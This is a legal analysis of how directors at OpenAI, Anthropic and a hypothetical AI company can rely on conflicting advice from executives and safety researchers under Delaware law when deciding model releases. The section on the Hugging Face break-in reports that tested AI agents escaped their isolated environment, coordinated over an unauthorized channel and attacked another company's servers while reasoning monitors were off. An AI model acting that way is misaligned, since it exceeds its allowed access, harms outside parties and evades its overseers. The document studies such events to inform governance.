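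In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with legal requirements such as California's SB 53. OpenAI says the older framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain considers the new one weaker. For example, the older framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". A researcher who objects to a release should say which framework it would breach, because breaching the newer one may be illegal, while breaching the older one may only break a promise.

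### How section 141(e) sorts the advisers

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to a nonprofit that has no stock. Section 141(j) of the Delaware Code extends all of section 141, including the protection that section 141(e) gives directors who rely on advice, to nonstock corporations unless their charters provide otherwise. It treats a nonstock corporation's governing body as its board. Kolter and his colleagues can therefore rely on advice on the same terms as the directors of a stock corporation.

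OpenAI's two corporations make it harder to say who counts as an insider. The statute sets conditions for relying on "any other person" that do not apply to "the corporation's officers or employees". OpenAI's researchers appear to work for the public benefit corporation, so on a literal reading they count as employees when they advise that corporation's board, but as "any other person" when they advise the nonprofit's committee.

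| Source of advice | To the public benefit corporation's board | To the nonprofit's safety committee |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Officers | "Any other person", unless they are also officers of the nonprofit |
| Safety researchers | Employees | Probably "any other person" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Officers and employees | Probably "any other person" |
| Safety and Security Committee | "Any other person", because it is another corporation's committee | Not applicable, though the nonprofit's other directors can rely on it as a board committee |
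| Outside evaluators | "Any other person" | "Any other person" |
| An AI model | Unsettled | Unsettled |

A court might not read the statute this literally. In September 2026, every director of the public benefit corporation also sat on the nonprofit's board, and the California agreement requires the corporation to lend the nonprofit its employees when the nonprofit reasonably needs them. The difference would also rarely matter for researchers, since a committee member could easily show that a biological weapons specialist, for example, is an expert in that field. It could matter if the committee relied on a sales executive's assurance that a model was safe.

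Outside evaluators must meet both conditions whichever board they advise. The company, or someone acting for it, must also have selected them. If an independent academic tests a released model and emails the directors about a serious flaw, section 141(e) does not protect the directors for relying on the email. They can still act on it, and the business judgment rule would ordinarily protect their decision.

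OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names four organizations that will evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The program has procedures for disclosing conflicts of interest and resolving disputes, which could help directors show that the company chose its evaluators carefully. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the evaluators' access appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. The directors need to know about these limits before they treat the evaluators' approval as an answer to concerns raised by the company's own researchers.

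### Advice written by an AI model

An AI model might run most of the tests on a new model, interpret the results and write the report that goes to the board. It is unsettled whether directors can rely on such a report under section 141(e), because nobody has established whether an AI model can be "any other person" within the meaning of the statute.

The statute's wording suggests that software can't be an adviser on whom directors may rely. Section 141(b) requires each director to be "a natural person", which means a human being. Section 141(e) uses the broader word "person", which allows directors to rely on organizations such as law firms and testing laboratories. But these organizations are legal persons, which can own property and be sued for their mistakes. Nothing in section 141 suggests that "person" also covers software.

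Directors may be able to rely on the report in other ways. Automated test logs are probably among "the records of the corporation", although a model's opinion that a release is safe is harder to call a record. Directors may also rely on a report that an employee presents. If a safety researcher checks the AI's work and adopts its conclusions, the report is effectively the researcher's own, just as an engineer's report is still the engineer's when a computer did the calculations.

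Directors get much less protection when the employee who forwards the report does not understand it, as when Van Gorkom described a merger agreement he had not read. If the directors know that no human has checked an assessment, they are in effect relying on the model.

Directors must also rely on the advice in good faith. Suppose researchers object to a release, and executives respond with a favorable assessment that the new model wrote about itself. A director without technical training can see that this is a poor answer. An assessment by a second model would be better, especially if staff had compared its earlier assessments with those of human testers. That comparison would give the directors evidence that the second model was competent and that the company had chosen it with care.

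Such evidence would be useful even if a court held that a model is not a person. The business judgment rule would still apply, as it does to the academic's email, and a well-tested AI evaluator might inform the directors better than a hurried human one. But if the AI's report conflicts with the researchers' advice, the directors should ask someone who understands both to explain the difference.

### The Hugging Face break-in

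In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, which summarizes what OpenAI and outside investigators later published, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized channel, and around 700 took part in the attack.

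In May a team of employees noticed agents communicating on an improvised message board but did not understand what this meant. On June 27 staff traced suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. The automated monitors that check models' written reasoning were not running on these tests, so the directors could have learned nothing from a lack of alerts.

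It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about these signs before the attack. If nobody did, a plaintiff could not show that its members ignored a red flag, and would have to argue that they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for receiving such warnings. Kolter's testimony that the committee reviewed models and asked for more data would make that hard to prove.

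If a researcher warns that the next model could escape from its test environment, the directors can't dismiss the idea as speculation now that they know about the attack. They would need to know what has changed since July.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes some of those changes. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company also monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. OpenAI acknowledged that isolated environments alone could not contain its most capable models.

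OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls for structured safety documents before frontier reinforcement learning runs continue, but says the company is still working toward full safety cases. A safety case could be very useful to a board with divided advisers, because researchers who disagree with it can identify the step they reject, and the directors can ask the executives to defend that step. But its writers are arguing for one conclusion, so the directors should read the objection too.

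### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not explain what they had done. Balesni believed it had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job.

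The researchers gave a fuller account in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other groups (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. The three also mentioned rumors about a board-level memo and said nobody had put that accusation to them.

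Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats soon responded to the dispute by asking Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight existed.

OpenAI may be right about the firings. A company can dismiss employees who mishandle confidential information, and directors who examine the evidence may honestly conclude that these employees did. But the remaining researchers may believe their colleagues were fired for speaking up, and some may keep quiet even if that belief is wrong. Others may be unsure what they can tell outside evaluators. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set clear rules for such contacts. The directors could therefore receive less information from both their own staff and outside evaluators.

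This would not be enough for a stockholder to win a lawsuit. As with the reports of retaliation at Boeing, the plaintiff would have to connect the firings to the harm, for example by showing that a researcher had discovered the danger but was too afraid to report it.

The firings matter more to how the directors can defend their next decision. If the Safety and Security Committee reviews a new model and finds no objections in the file, its members can't safely assume that the researchers all agree, because they have received a letter warning that employees are afraid to speak. If they ignore the letter, a plaintiff could argue that they avoided learning about objections. They can address this by asking the researchers for their views without executives in the room, and by checking whether anyone has used the anonymous reporting channel that SB 53 requires. If nobody objects after that, the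 committee has a much better claim to be informed.

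## Anthropic: directors' duties in a public benefit corporation

Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors follow the general rule for such companies and weigh stockholders' profits against other interests, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore those profits when they decide questions of safety, because two attorneys general insisted on it. The law protects Anthropic's directors generously if they are informed when they decide, so what they know about disagreements among their advisers matters here too.

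### Three interests to balance

Under section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the board of a public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Section 362 defines a public benefit broadly, as any positive effect on, or reduction of harm to, people, communities or interests other than stockholders as such.

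The statute does not rank the three interests. Suppose researchers warn that a new model could help criminals shut down hospitals. Patients are clearly among the people affected, but section 365 does not specify how much revenue the directors should give up to make them safer.

The rest of Delaware's corporation law applies to public benefit corporations except where the special provisions differ. Directors can therefore rely on officers, employees and experts under section 141(e), whichever of the three interests the advice concerns.

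### Meta and harm outside the company

Laster (2024) explained in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* that directors of an ordinary corporation have a narrower task. James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, argued that sensible investors spread their money across many companies, so their returns depend on the whole economy. A company can raise its own profits by pushing costs onto others, as a polluting factory does. McRitchie said that Meta's directors had done this and so had harmed Meta's stockholders through their investments in other companies.

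Some of the evidence came from Meta's own staff. According to the complaint, internal analyses found that heavier use of Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls, and Meta took no action because it needed young users. Internal memos also reported that a change to Facebook's algorithm had made the site "an angrier place". Mark Zuckerberg allegedly refused changes that would have reduced both the harm and people's use of the site. The board pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety, but in 2021 Meta had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares.

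Laster dismissed the suit. Directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that company, not as owners of a wider portfolio. He accepted that a company can profit by harming others, but noted that regulation or taxes can deal with this. A company can also give its directors different duties in its charter.

If safety researchers warn Meta's directors that a model would help scammers steal from people who have never used a Meta product, the directors can still delay the release, but they have to justify the delay by Meta's long-term value. They could cite lawsuits, new regulation or lost trust, and a court would rarely question that judgment. Anthropic's directors don't need such a reason, because the harm to those people is itself a reason to delay.

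### Which state's law applies

The law of the state where a company is incorporated generally governs its directors' duties, regardless of where the company has its offices or where a stockholder sues.

| Developer | State of incorporation | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware | Public benefit corporation |
| OpenAI | Delaware | Public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit |
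| Alphabet (Google) | Delaware | Ordinary corporation |
| Meta | Delaware (as of 2024) | Ordinary corporation |
| Microsoft | Washington | Ordinary corporation |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Texas | Ordinary corporation |

Delaware law therefore does not govern the duties of directors at Microsoft or SpaceX. Judges in Washington and Texas may find Delaware decisions persuasive, but they don't have to follow them. Delaware's corporation law also does not determine whether a developer has broken a safety statute such as California's SB 53, or whether it must compensate someone injured by its model.

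### When the law treats the duty as met

Section 365(b) treats directors as having met their duties to the company and its stockholders if a decision that involves the balance is

- informed,
- disinterested, and
- "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve."

The most detailed ruling on these conditions is Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* MPower, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, urgently needed cash in January 2025. Two of its lenders offered $20 million on terms that could raise their share of the company from about 25% to nearly 85%. A committee of three independent directors hired its own advisers, looked for other offers and approved the deal. Stockholders sued, complaining mainly that the search had not been thorough. Cook dismissed the case in July 2026.

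The stockholders conceded that the committee members were disinterested. Cook treated the third condition as a test for waste, which a decision fails only if the company gets nothing at all for what it gives. A model release that brings in any revenue would almost always pass, so in most disputes over a release, the directors' protection would depend on whether they were informed.

Section 365(b) also indirectly protects advisers. Directors who meet its conditions have not breached their duties, so, as Cook noted, nobody can be liable for aiding a breach. In the Rural/Metro case, by contrast, the bank was liable because the directors had breached their duties. If a testing laboratory misled Anthropic's directors and they still met the conditions, stockholders could not sue the laboratory for aiding a breach, though Anthropic might have a claim for fraud or breach of contract.

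### What directors must know when their advisers disagree

The statute does not define "informed". Cook started from the usual duty to consider all material information reasonably available, but he did not decide how careless directors must be to lose the protection. For an ordinary business decision, the standard would be gross negligence, which he described as close to recklessness. A sale of control might call for a stricter test of reasonableness. Since releasing a model is not a sale of control, gross negligence probably applies.

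A wider range of information matters to the directors of a public benefit corporation. Meta's directors might argue that a danger to outsiders was immaterial because it would never cost Meta anything. Anthropic's directors can't argue that, because they have to weigh the interests of the people in danger. If Anthropic's researchers believe a model could help someone make a pathogen, the directors need to know this even if the company would never face a lawsuit over it.

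As in *Van Gorkom*, directors who hear only from the executives may not be informed. If they also hear from the researchers and consider what each group says about the danger, they are very likely informed, whichever group they believe.

Cook wrote in his opinion that plaintiffs who claim that directors did not act reasonably to inform themselves must show this "as to the three interests" that section 365(a) lists. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) reads this as requiring a failure on all three. This could cause trouble because, taken literally, the requirement would protect a board that studied the sales forecast carefully but ignored the danger to the public, since the board was informed about one interest.

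That would be a strange result, since directors can't balance an interest they know nothing about. Cook did not need to go so far, because the MPower stockholders had complained only about the search for a better deal, which concerned their own financial interests. The law firm Cooley itself advises boards that their protection depends on being informed about all three interests and visibly weighing them. A serious safety warning may bear on all three anyway, since it concerns the people the model could hurt, the company's stated purpose, and the stockholders whose shares would fall after a disaster.

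MPower's committee had also received conflicting advice. The company's lawyer recommended a stockholder vote on the deal and the chief executive agreed, but one of the lenders' representatives on the board opposed it. Stockholders who together owned more than half the company also asked for a vote, but the committee approved the deal without one. Cook did not treat the rejected advice as evidence that the committee was uninformed. This is only modest support for directors who overrule their safety researchers, because the stockholders had admitted that they could not show gross negligence.

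Cook also criticized the stockholders for not inspecting the company's books and records before they sued. They argued that nothing in the record showed any balancing, but they had to allege facts showing there had been none. An Anthropic stockholder would presumably ask for the minutes first. If the minutes showed that the directors discussed only revenue and launch dates, the stockholder would have a much better complaint than MPower's investors did.

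### Bad faith and damages

Directors who consciously disregard a duty normally lose the protection of an exculpation clause, but section 365(c) makes an exception for the duty to balance. If a director has no conflict of interest, failing to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when a court applies an exculpation clause or the company reimburses the director's legal costs. A company can remove this exception in its charter.

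Cook thought a plaintiff might conceivably show bad faith if directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the interests. But he added that section 365(c) seemed to rule out even that claim where the decision-makers had no conflict. MPower's directors had not relied on the provision, so he did not decide the point.

The duty that distinguishes a public benefit corporation is therefore the one its directors can breach with the least personal liability. If Anthropic's directors approved a release without considering anyone outside the company, they would probably owe no damages for failing to balance interests, provided that the company's charter has an exculpation clause and keeps the statutory exception.

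The exception covers only a failure to balance, so it should not help directors who knowingly let the company break SB 53 or ignored a red flag about a violation. A plaintiff who had a good warning from a researcher as evidence would try to bring a claim of that kind. The provision concerns damages and the reimbursement of directors, so it does not by itself stop a court from ordering the company to reconsider.

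A director with a conflict of interest loses the exception, but owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict unless it would at an ordinary corporation. An Anthropic director who held shares worth $50 million would probably still count as disinterested when deciding whether to release a model, but one who would receive $50 million only if the model launched by December probably would not.

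### Who can sue

The people a public benefit corporation is supposed to help cannot enforce its directors' duty to balance competing interests. Under section 365(b), directors owe them no duty merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are materially affected by the company's conduct. Hospital patients, for example, could not sue Anthropic's directors for giving their safety too little weight, although they might sue the company if they were injured.

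Only stockholders can bring the claim, and section 367 requires them to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares when they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or stock with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less.

Anthropic's listing on Nasdaq in November 2026 lowered the stake that shareholders need in order to sue from 2% of its shares to $2 million worth. At the $965 billion valuation from its funding round in May, 2% would have been worth about $19 billion. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion when trading began, which would put 2% at $30 billion. At the offering price of $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), $2 million is about 24,100 shares, so 241 people with a hundred shares each could sue together, or a safety researcher with that many could sue alone.

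A stockholder who brings the claim as a derivative suit must also meet the usual conditions, including the rules on demand. On a plain reading, however, the threshold covers only suits to enforce the balance, so a stockholder who accused the directors of knowingly breaking the law could sue with far fewer shares.

At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must also send its stockholders a statement of its public benefit objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and how well it has done. If Anthropic's statement listed thorough testing before release as a standard, and the minutes showed that the board had knowingly skipped it, stockholders could use the two documents together as evidence against the directors.

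### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

The public benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to the prospectus it filed in October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The wording has changed once since 2021, when the charter referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" (Willison, 2026).

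According to the prospectus, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. It does so through a special class of stock that carries no right to profits and few other votes. Anthropic's seven founders control another special share, which gives them 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.

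According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), the board had seven seats in early October, before the listing. The trust could fill four of them, but one of those was vacant, which left three trust directors and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei could break ties at the time, so if the trust's directors had all sided with the safety researchers and the other three with the executives, he could have settled the matter by himself. Loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again before it listed.

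The directors owe the same duties regardless of who elected them. Cook noted that a director is not presumed to lack independence just because a particular party chose them. A plaintiff therefore could not dismiss a vote for the researchers as obedience to the trust, or a vote for release as obedience to the founders, on that basis alone.

If its directors ignored the researchers, the trust could replace them without proving bad faith or even carelessness, which most stockholders can't do. People have long doubted how secure this power is. Before the prospectus appeared, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees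 together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

### Who decides on a release

The cover of the prospectus explains who elects the directors but not who decides whether to release a model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, writes that the filing shows who can pause a release, and urges investors to test whether that authority "survives a missed revenue target". The people who can pause a release may not be directors, and they may not have the power to approve one.

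The trust probably does not make these decisions itself. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) said the company did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The company expected the trust to ensure that its leaders had reason to check models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market first. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that the original design entitled the trustees to advance notice of certain important board actions. It isn't clear whether a major release would be one of them.

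The board can vote on a model's release or leave the decision to executives, and its choice affects the directors' protection. Section 365(b) protects a director's decision, but if executives release a model without asking the board, the directors may not have made a decision. A stockholder would then have to claim that the directors failed in their oversight, which requires showing bad faith. If the directors vote, the stockholder can also argue that they were uninformed.

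### Freedom to be cautious, or wider discretion

Supporters of the public benefit corporation say it lets directors act on concerns that an ordinary board would have to set aside. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis cites Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even directors who thought Musk was the wrong owner would have had to accept, because his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation, but directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused. The MPower ruling supports Gadinis, since Cook held that such directors need not pursue the highest price to the exclusion of other interests. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's directors could give up a profitable launch because their researchers thought it would endanger the public.

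But the directors are equally free to decide the other way. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes section 365(b) as in effect a business judgment rule written into the statute. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. In a dispute over a release, both sides could appeal to the company's stated purpose. The researchers would stress "responsible" development, and the executives would say that humanity benefits when a careful company stays ahead of careless ones. A director who honestly accepted either argument would have balanced the interests.

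When advisers disagree, the public benefit form mostly widens the directors' discretion. An ordinary board can usually justify a delay by citing the lawsuits and regulation that might follow an accident, so the extra freedom matters mainly when nearly all the harm would fall on outsiders. The form also helps the researchers somewhat, because the directors need to find out about danger to the public and can't treat it as irrelevant. The statute still leaves the choice to the directors and makes it hard to collect damages from them for choosing badly.

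The Cornell professor Sarah Kreps told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Even directors who still put the public benefit first may not achieve much. Fortune (2026) describes a paper arguing that the OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman harmed investors and their own cause, since Altman returned and leading safety researchers later left. Anthropic's directors could face similar resistance if they stopped a launch that the founders and most employees wanted, because those groups can apparently overrule the trust that elects most of the board.

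## A worked release decision in which executives and safety researchers disagree

The company in this example, its directors and all its figures are invented. The company is a Delaware public benefit corporation that develops AI models and is listed on a stock exchange. Its seven-member board consists of the chief executive and six outside directors. Its charter exculpates directors and senior officers as far as Delaware law allows.

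The company has a new model that can write and run software. Its safety researchers fear that criminals could use the model to shut down a payments network for several days. Executives and researchers agree that such an incident would cost the company about $20 billion in lawsuits, fines and lost customers, but executives put the chance of one at 0.5% and the researchers at 8%. Engineers could build a better safeguard in two months, and both groups assume it would remove the risk. Waiting for it would cost $400 million in lost sales.

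### What the two estimates imply

The expected loss is the chance of an incident multiplied by its cost.

| | Executives | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident | 0.5% | 8% |
| Expected loss from releasing now | $100 million | $1.6 billion |
| Cost of a two-month delay | $400 million | $400 million |
| Cheaper choice for the company | Release, by $300 million | Delay, by $1.2 billion |

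The two choices cost the same when the chance is 2%, because 2% of $20 billion is $400 million. Above that, delay is cheaper.

A director could favor delay even if the researchers haven't convinced her. Suppose she thinks one of the two estimates is right but isn't sure which. If she gives the researchers a one-in-five chance of being right, her own estimate is a fifth of 8% plus four-fifths of 0.5%, which is 2%. If she gives them a higher chance than that, she should prefer to wait.

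These sums leave out losses that the company would never have to pay for, which directors of a public benefit corporation must also consider. If the incident cost shops and banks a further $60 billion, the break-even chance would fall to 0.5%, and even the executives' estimate would no longer support an immediate release. But section 365 of the corporation statute doesn't specify how to weigh other people's losses against stockholders' money, so the directors don't have to calculate it this way.

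A Delaware court would not decide which estimate was right. In the 2026 Boeing ruling, Zurn quotes an earlier judge's remark that it is "almost impossible for a court, in hindsight" to tell whether directors evaluated a risk properly. The researchers put the chance of an incident at sixteen times the executives' figure, so if one happens, almost anyone looking back will believe the researchers. But events with a 0.5% chance do sometimes happen, so one incident can't prove that the executives' estimate was unreasonable when they made it.

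In versions A to D below, the company releases the model and the incident happens four months later. Without first making a demand on the board, a stockholder then brings a derivative suit to recover the $20 billion from the directors and officers. Under the *Zuckerberg* test, the stockholder has to disqualify at least half of the seven directors, which means four. In version E, the company delays and no incident happens.

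### Version A: the memo never reaches the board

The researchers set out their 8% estimate in a memo to the chief executive, who keeps it from the other directors. The chief executive tells them that testing is complete and that the chance of an incident is about 0.5%, and they vote for the release.

The six outsiders are in much the same position as DAVA's directors, who never heard about the doubts inside their law firm. Section 141(e) protects the outsiders if they honestly believed the chief executive, and the business judgment rule protects their decision unless they were grossly negligent.

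The *Trans Union* ruling is the main difficulty for the outside directors, because it faulted directors who failed to ask questions that would have revealed their managers' opposition. In the first Disney ruling, Veasey wrote that a board need not consider facts "out of the Board's reasonable reach". A memo in the chief executive's files may be out of reach, but the directors could have phoned the head of safety research. It is therefore uncertain whether outside directors who never asked about the researchers' views took enough care. The uncertainty matters little in a suit for damages, since the exculpation clause covers even gross negligence.

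The stockholder could not base an oversight claim on the memo, because the 2026 Boeing ruling requires that the directors actually saw the warning. The stockholder would instead have to argue that the board had no system for hearing about safety, as in the Blue Bell case. The outcome would depend on why the memo didn't reach the board. If a board committee regularly heard from the researchers and the chief executive kept this one memo off its agenda, the court would probably dismiss the claim, because the board had a system and an officer bypassed it. If the researchers could reach the directors only through the chief executive, the claim might survive. A committee that met regularly but heard only from executives would be a harder case.

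The chief executive faces a serious risk of liability. The test in *Haley* is whether a reasonable director would have considered the memo significant, and one surely would have, because its estimate was sixteen times higher. The exculpation clause doesn't cover an officer in a derivative suit, and section 141(e) doesn't protect someone who withholds advice.

The stockholder may still be unable to sue the chief executive. The claim belongs to the company, and six directors who did nothing disloyal can decide whether to pursue it. In the 2026 Boeing case, Zurn dismissed the claims against thirteen officers as well as the directors because the stockholders had not shown that a demand on the board would be futile. The less the directors knew, the harder it is for a stockholder to sue the officer who kept them uninformed. The board could bring the claim itself, and if the $20 billion loss bankrupted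 the company, an administrator could sue without the old board's permission, as happened at Teligent.

### Version B: one line from the chief executive

This time the chief executive tells the board that some of the safety team would like more time, but that management is comfortable with the risk. Nobody asks who objects or why. The directors approve the release, and the minutes record only that they received an update on the model and voted.

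Section 141(e) gives these directors less help. They knew of an objection and could have had the memo within minutes, so their reliance on the chief executive looks "blind" in the sense used in *Trans Union*. The stockholder could also use the fifth showing from the first Disney ruling, that the board failed to consider something obvious. The directors could then lose both the business judgment rule's presumption and section 365(b)'s protection for informed decisions. Akerman lawyers warn in Law360 that the rule does not protect directors who "rubber-stamp management's technical assessments". They add that minutes recording only an update on AI, with no questions and no action, do not help the directors.

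A court might not find gross negligence. Zurn describes gross negligence as conduct "akin to recklessness", and cites a statutory definition of recklessness that requires a person to be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregard it. Directors who heard only that some colleagues wanted more time may not have been aware of a risk that large. Another judge might reply that the remark was enough to oblige the directors to ask about it.

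Whatever a court decided about that, the exculpation clause would protect the directors from damages for carelessness. The clause matters most in this version because, without it, the six directors could face a $20 billion claim for failing to ask one question.

For an oversight claim, the chief executive's remark would have to be a red flag. Zurn quotes an earlier decision that red flags are useful only if they are waved in the directors' faces or are "visible to the careful observer". The directors could see the disagreement, but not the 8% estimate or the kind of attack the researchers feared. A court following Zurn would probably treat the remark as a "yellow flag" like those she found at Boeing, a warning about general risks that does not by itself require the board to act.

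The first Boeing ruling helps the stockholder somewhat. According to Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, the complaint alleged that the directors did not challenge managers' denial of a newspaper's claims about serious engineering defects. But a plane had already crashed by then, a much clearer warning than one vague sentence. The court would therefore probably dismiss the claim in version B, though dismissal is less certain than in version A. The stockholder would have a much better case if a director had cut off the discussion to keep the objection out of the minutes, since deliberate ignorance can be bad faith. The proof would usually be in emails or private conversations, which stockholders can now rarely obtain before suing.

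The chief executive did mention the disagreement, so this isn't complete concealment, but a reasonable director would still have wanted to know how far apart the two estimates were. As an officer, the chief executive could owe the company damages for a misleading summary, whether it was careless or dishonest. The stockholder would still face the same difficulty with the demand requirement as in version A.

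Suppose a researcher emails the full memo to every director a month after the release. Weinstein and colleagues discuss a 2022 ruling, *Garfield v. Allen*, which suggested that even a stockholder's letter to the board could be a red flag, because what matters is whether the directors knew of a serious problem and consciously ignored it. The email would not change how a court saw the original vote. But the directors could still restrict the model, and if they did nothing for three months, that would be a separate failure. Even then, they could argue that the memo described a business risk rather than a violation of the law.

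### Version C: both sides, an evaluator and a limited release

The board postpones its vote for two weeks. The executives and the researchers read each other's papers and then present their own. The directors choose an outside evaluator that does no other work for the company. They give it both papers and access to the model, and ask it how likely an incident is.

The evaluator estimates 3% for a full release and 1% for a release limited to customers whose identity the company has checked. The limited release would give up $100 million in sales.

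| Choice | Expected loss from an incident | Lost sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release now | $600 million | None | $600 million |
| Limited release now | $200 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| Two-month delay | None | $400 million | $400 million |

The directors approve the limited release, and the incident later happens. The minutes of the meeting record the researchers' objection, the executives' answer and the board's reasons, including the benefit to customers of having the model sooner.

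Section 141(e) lets the directors rely on both the executives and the evaluator. The evaluator meets the statute's two conditions for outside advisers, expertise and careful selection. The directors also avoided the main weakness in *Boardwalk*, where the second law firm advised only on whether it was reasonable to accept the first firm's opinion. Their evaluator saw both sides' evidence and answered the disputed question. The directors were clearly informed, so the business judgment rule and section 365(b) protect their decision, and they probably don't need the exculpation clause.

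An oversight claim would almost certainly fail, because the directors heard the warning and responded to it. It also helps them that the harm would come from other people's crimes. Zurn quotes a 2022 ruling, *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle*, that treats how much effort a company puts into preventing such crimes as a matter of business risk, "absent statutory or regulatory obligations". The judge in *Bingle* could still imagine an extreme case in which directors were liable for handling a business risk in bad faith. The exception for legal obligations matters more to AI developers now that California's SB 53 binds the largest of them to their safety frameworks.

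The directors' careful process before the vote would not excuse everything that followed. If the board learned from a report that the sales team had opened the model to anonymous customers, the directors would have to respond.

The executives face little risk over their estimate. Even if 0.5% was far too low, they gave it honestly to directors who could compare it with the researchers' figure. The directors in version C would pay nothing, and the directors in version B who asked no questions probably wouldn't either. But a court is much more likely to find that the version C directors did their duty.

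### Version D: a release the board knows is illegal

The company promised in its safety framework to complete a particular test before release, and it hasn't finished the test. The general counsel tells the board that releasing the model now would violate SB 53. Nobody doubts this advice. Finishing the test would take two months, and four of the seven directors vote to release the model anyway because they don't want to lose $400 million in sales.

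Section 141(e) does not protect those four directors, because they received one legal opinion and acted against it. The executives' view that the model is safe doesn't make the release legal. The business judgment rule doesn't protect them either, because directors may not knowingly cause the company to break the law for profit, as the court held in *Massey*. This version differs from version C because of a distinction that Zurn takes from an earlier ruling: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." An exculpation clause can't cover a knowing violation of the law. The special exception in section 365(c) doesn't protect them, since the complaint isn't that they balanced interests badly.

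A claim against the four would very probably survive a motion to dismiss. The stockholder could allege that they ignored a red flag, deliberately pursued illegal profit, or both, as the plaintiff did in the Regions Bank case.

Four directors are just enough to make a demand futile, if all four are still on the board when the stockholder sues. If two of them resigned first and independent newcomers took their seats, only two of the seven would face liability for the vote. The stockholder would then need another reason to disqualify at least two more directors.

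How much the four would owe is uncertain. The stockholder wants the whole $20 billion, not just the small penalty under SB 53, and so must show that the violation led to the incident. That is fairly easy if the unfinished test measured whether the model could attack payments networks. If it measured whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, the directors could argue that finishing it would not have prevented the incident.

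The claim might also never reach trial. A company can appoint a special litigation committee of independent directors to decide whether pursuing a derivative suit is in the company's interest. Weinstein and colleagues describe how this ended a suit against the directors of the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen, after the court had found that they faced a substantial likelihood of liability for ignoring red flags. The board added an independent director to serve as the committee's only member. The committee concluded that the suit was not worth pursuing, and in 2023 the court accepted that conclusion and dismissed the suit.

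If the case succeeded, the four directors might have to pay the damages themselves. Weinstein and colleagues warn that insurance may not cover this kind of liability, though insurers funded the first Boeing settlement. As in the Regions Bank case, hiring a law firm to investigate after the vote would help little unless the board also restricted the model.

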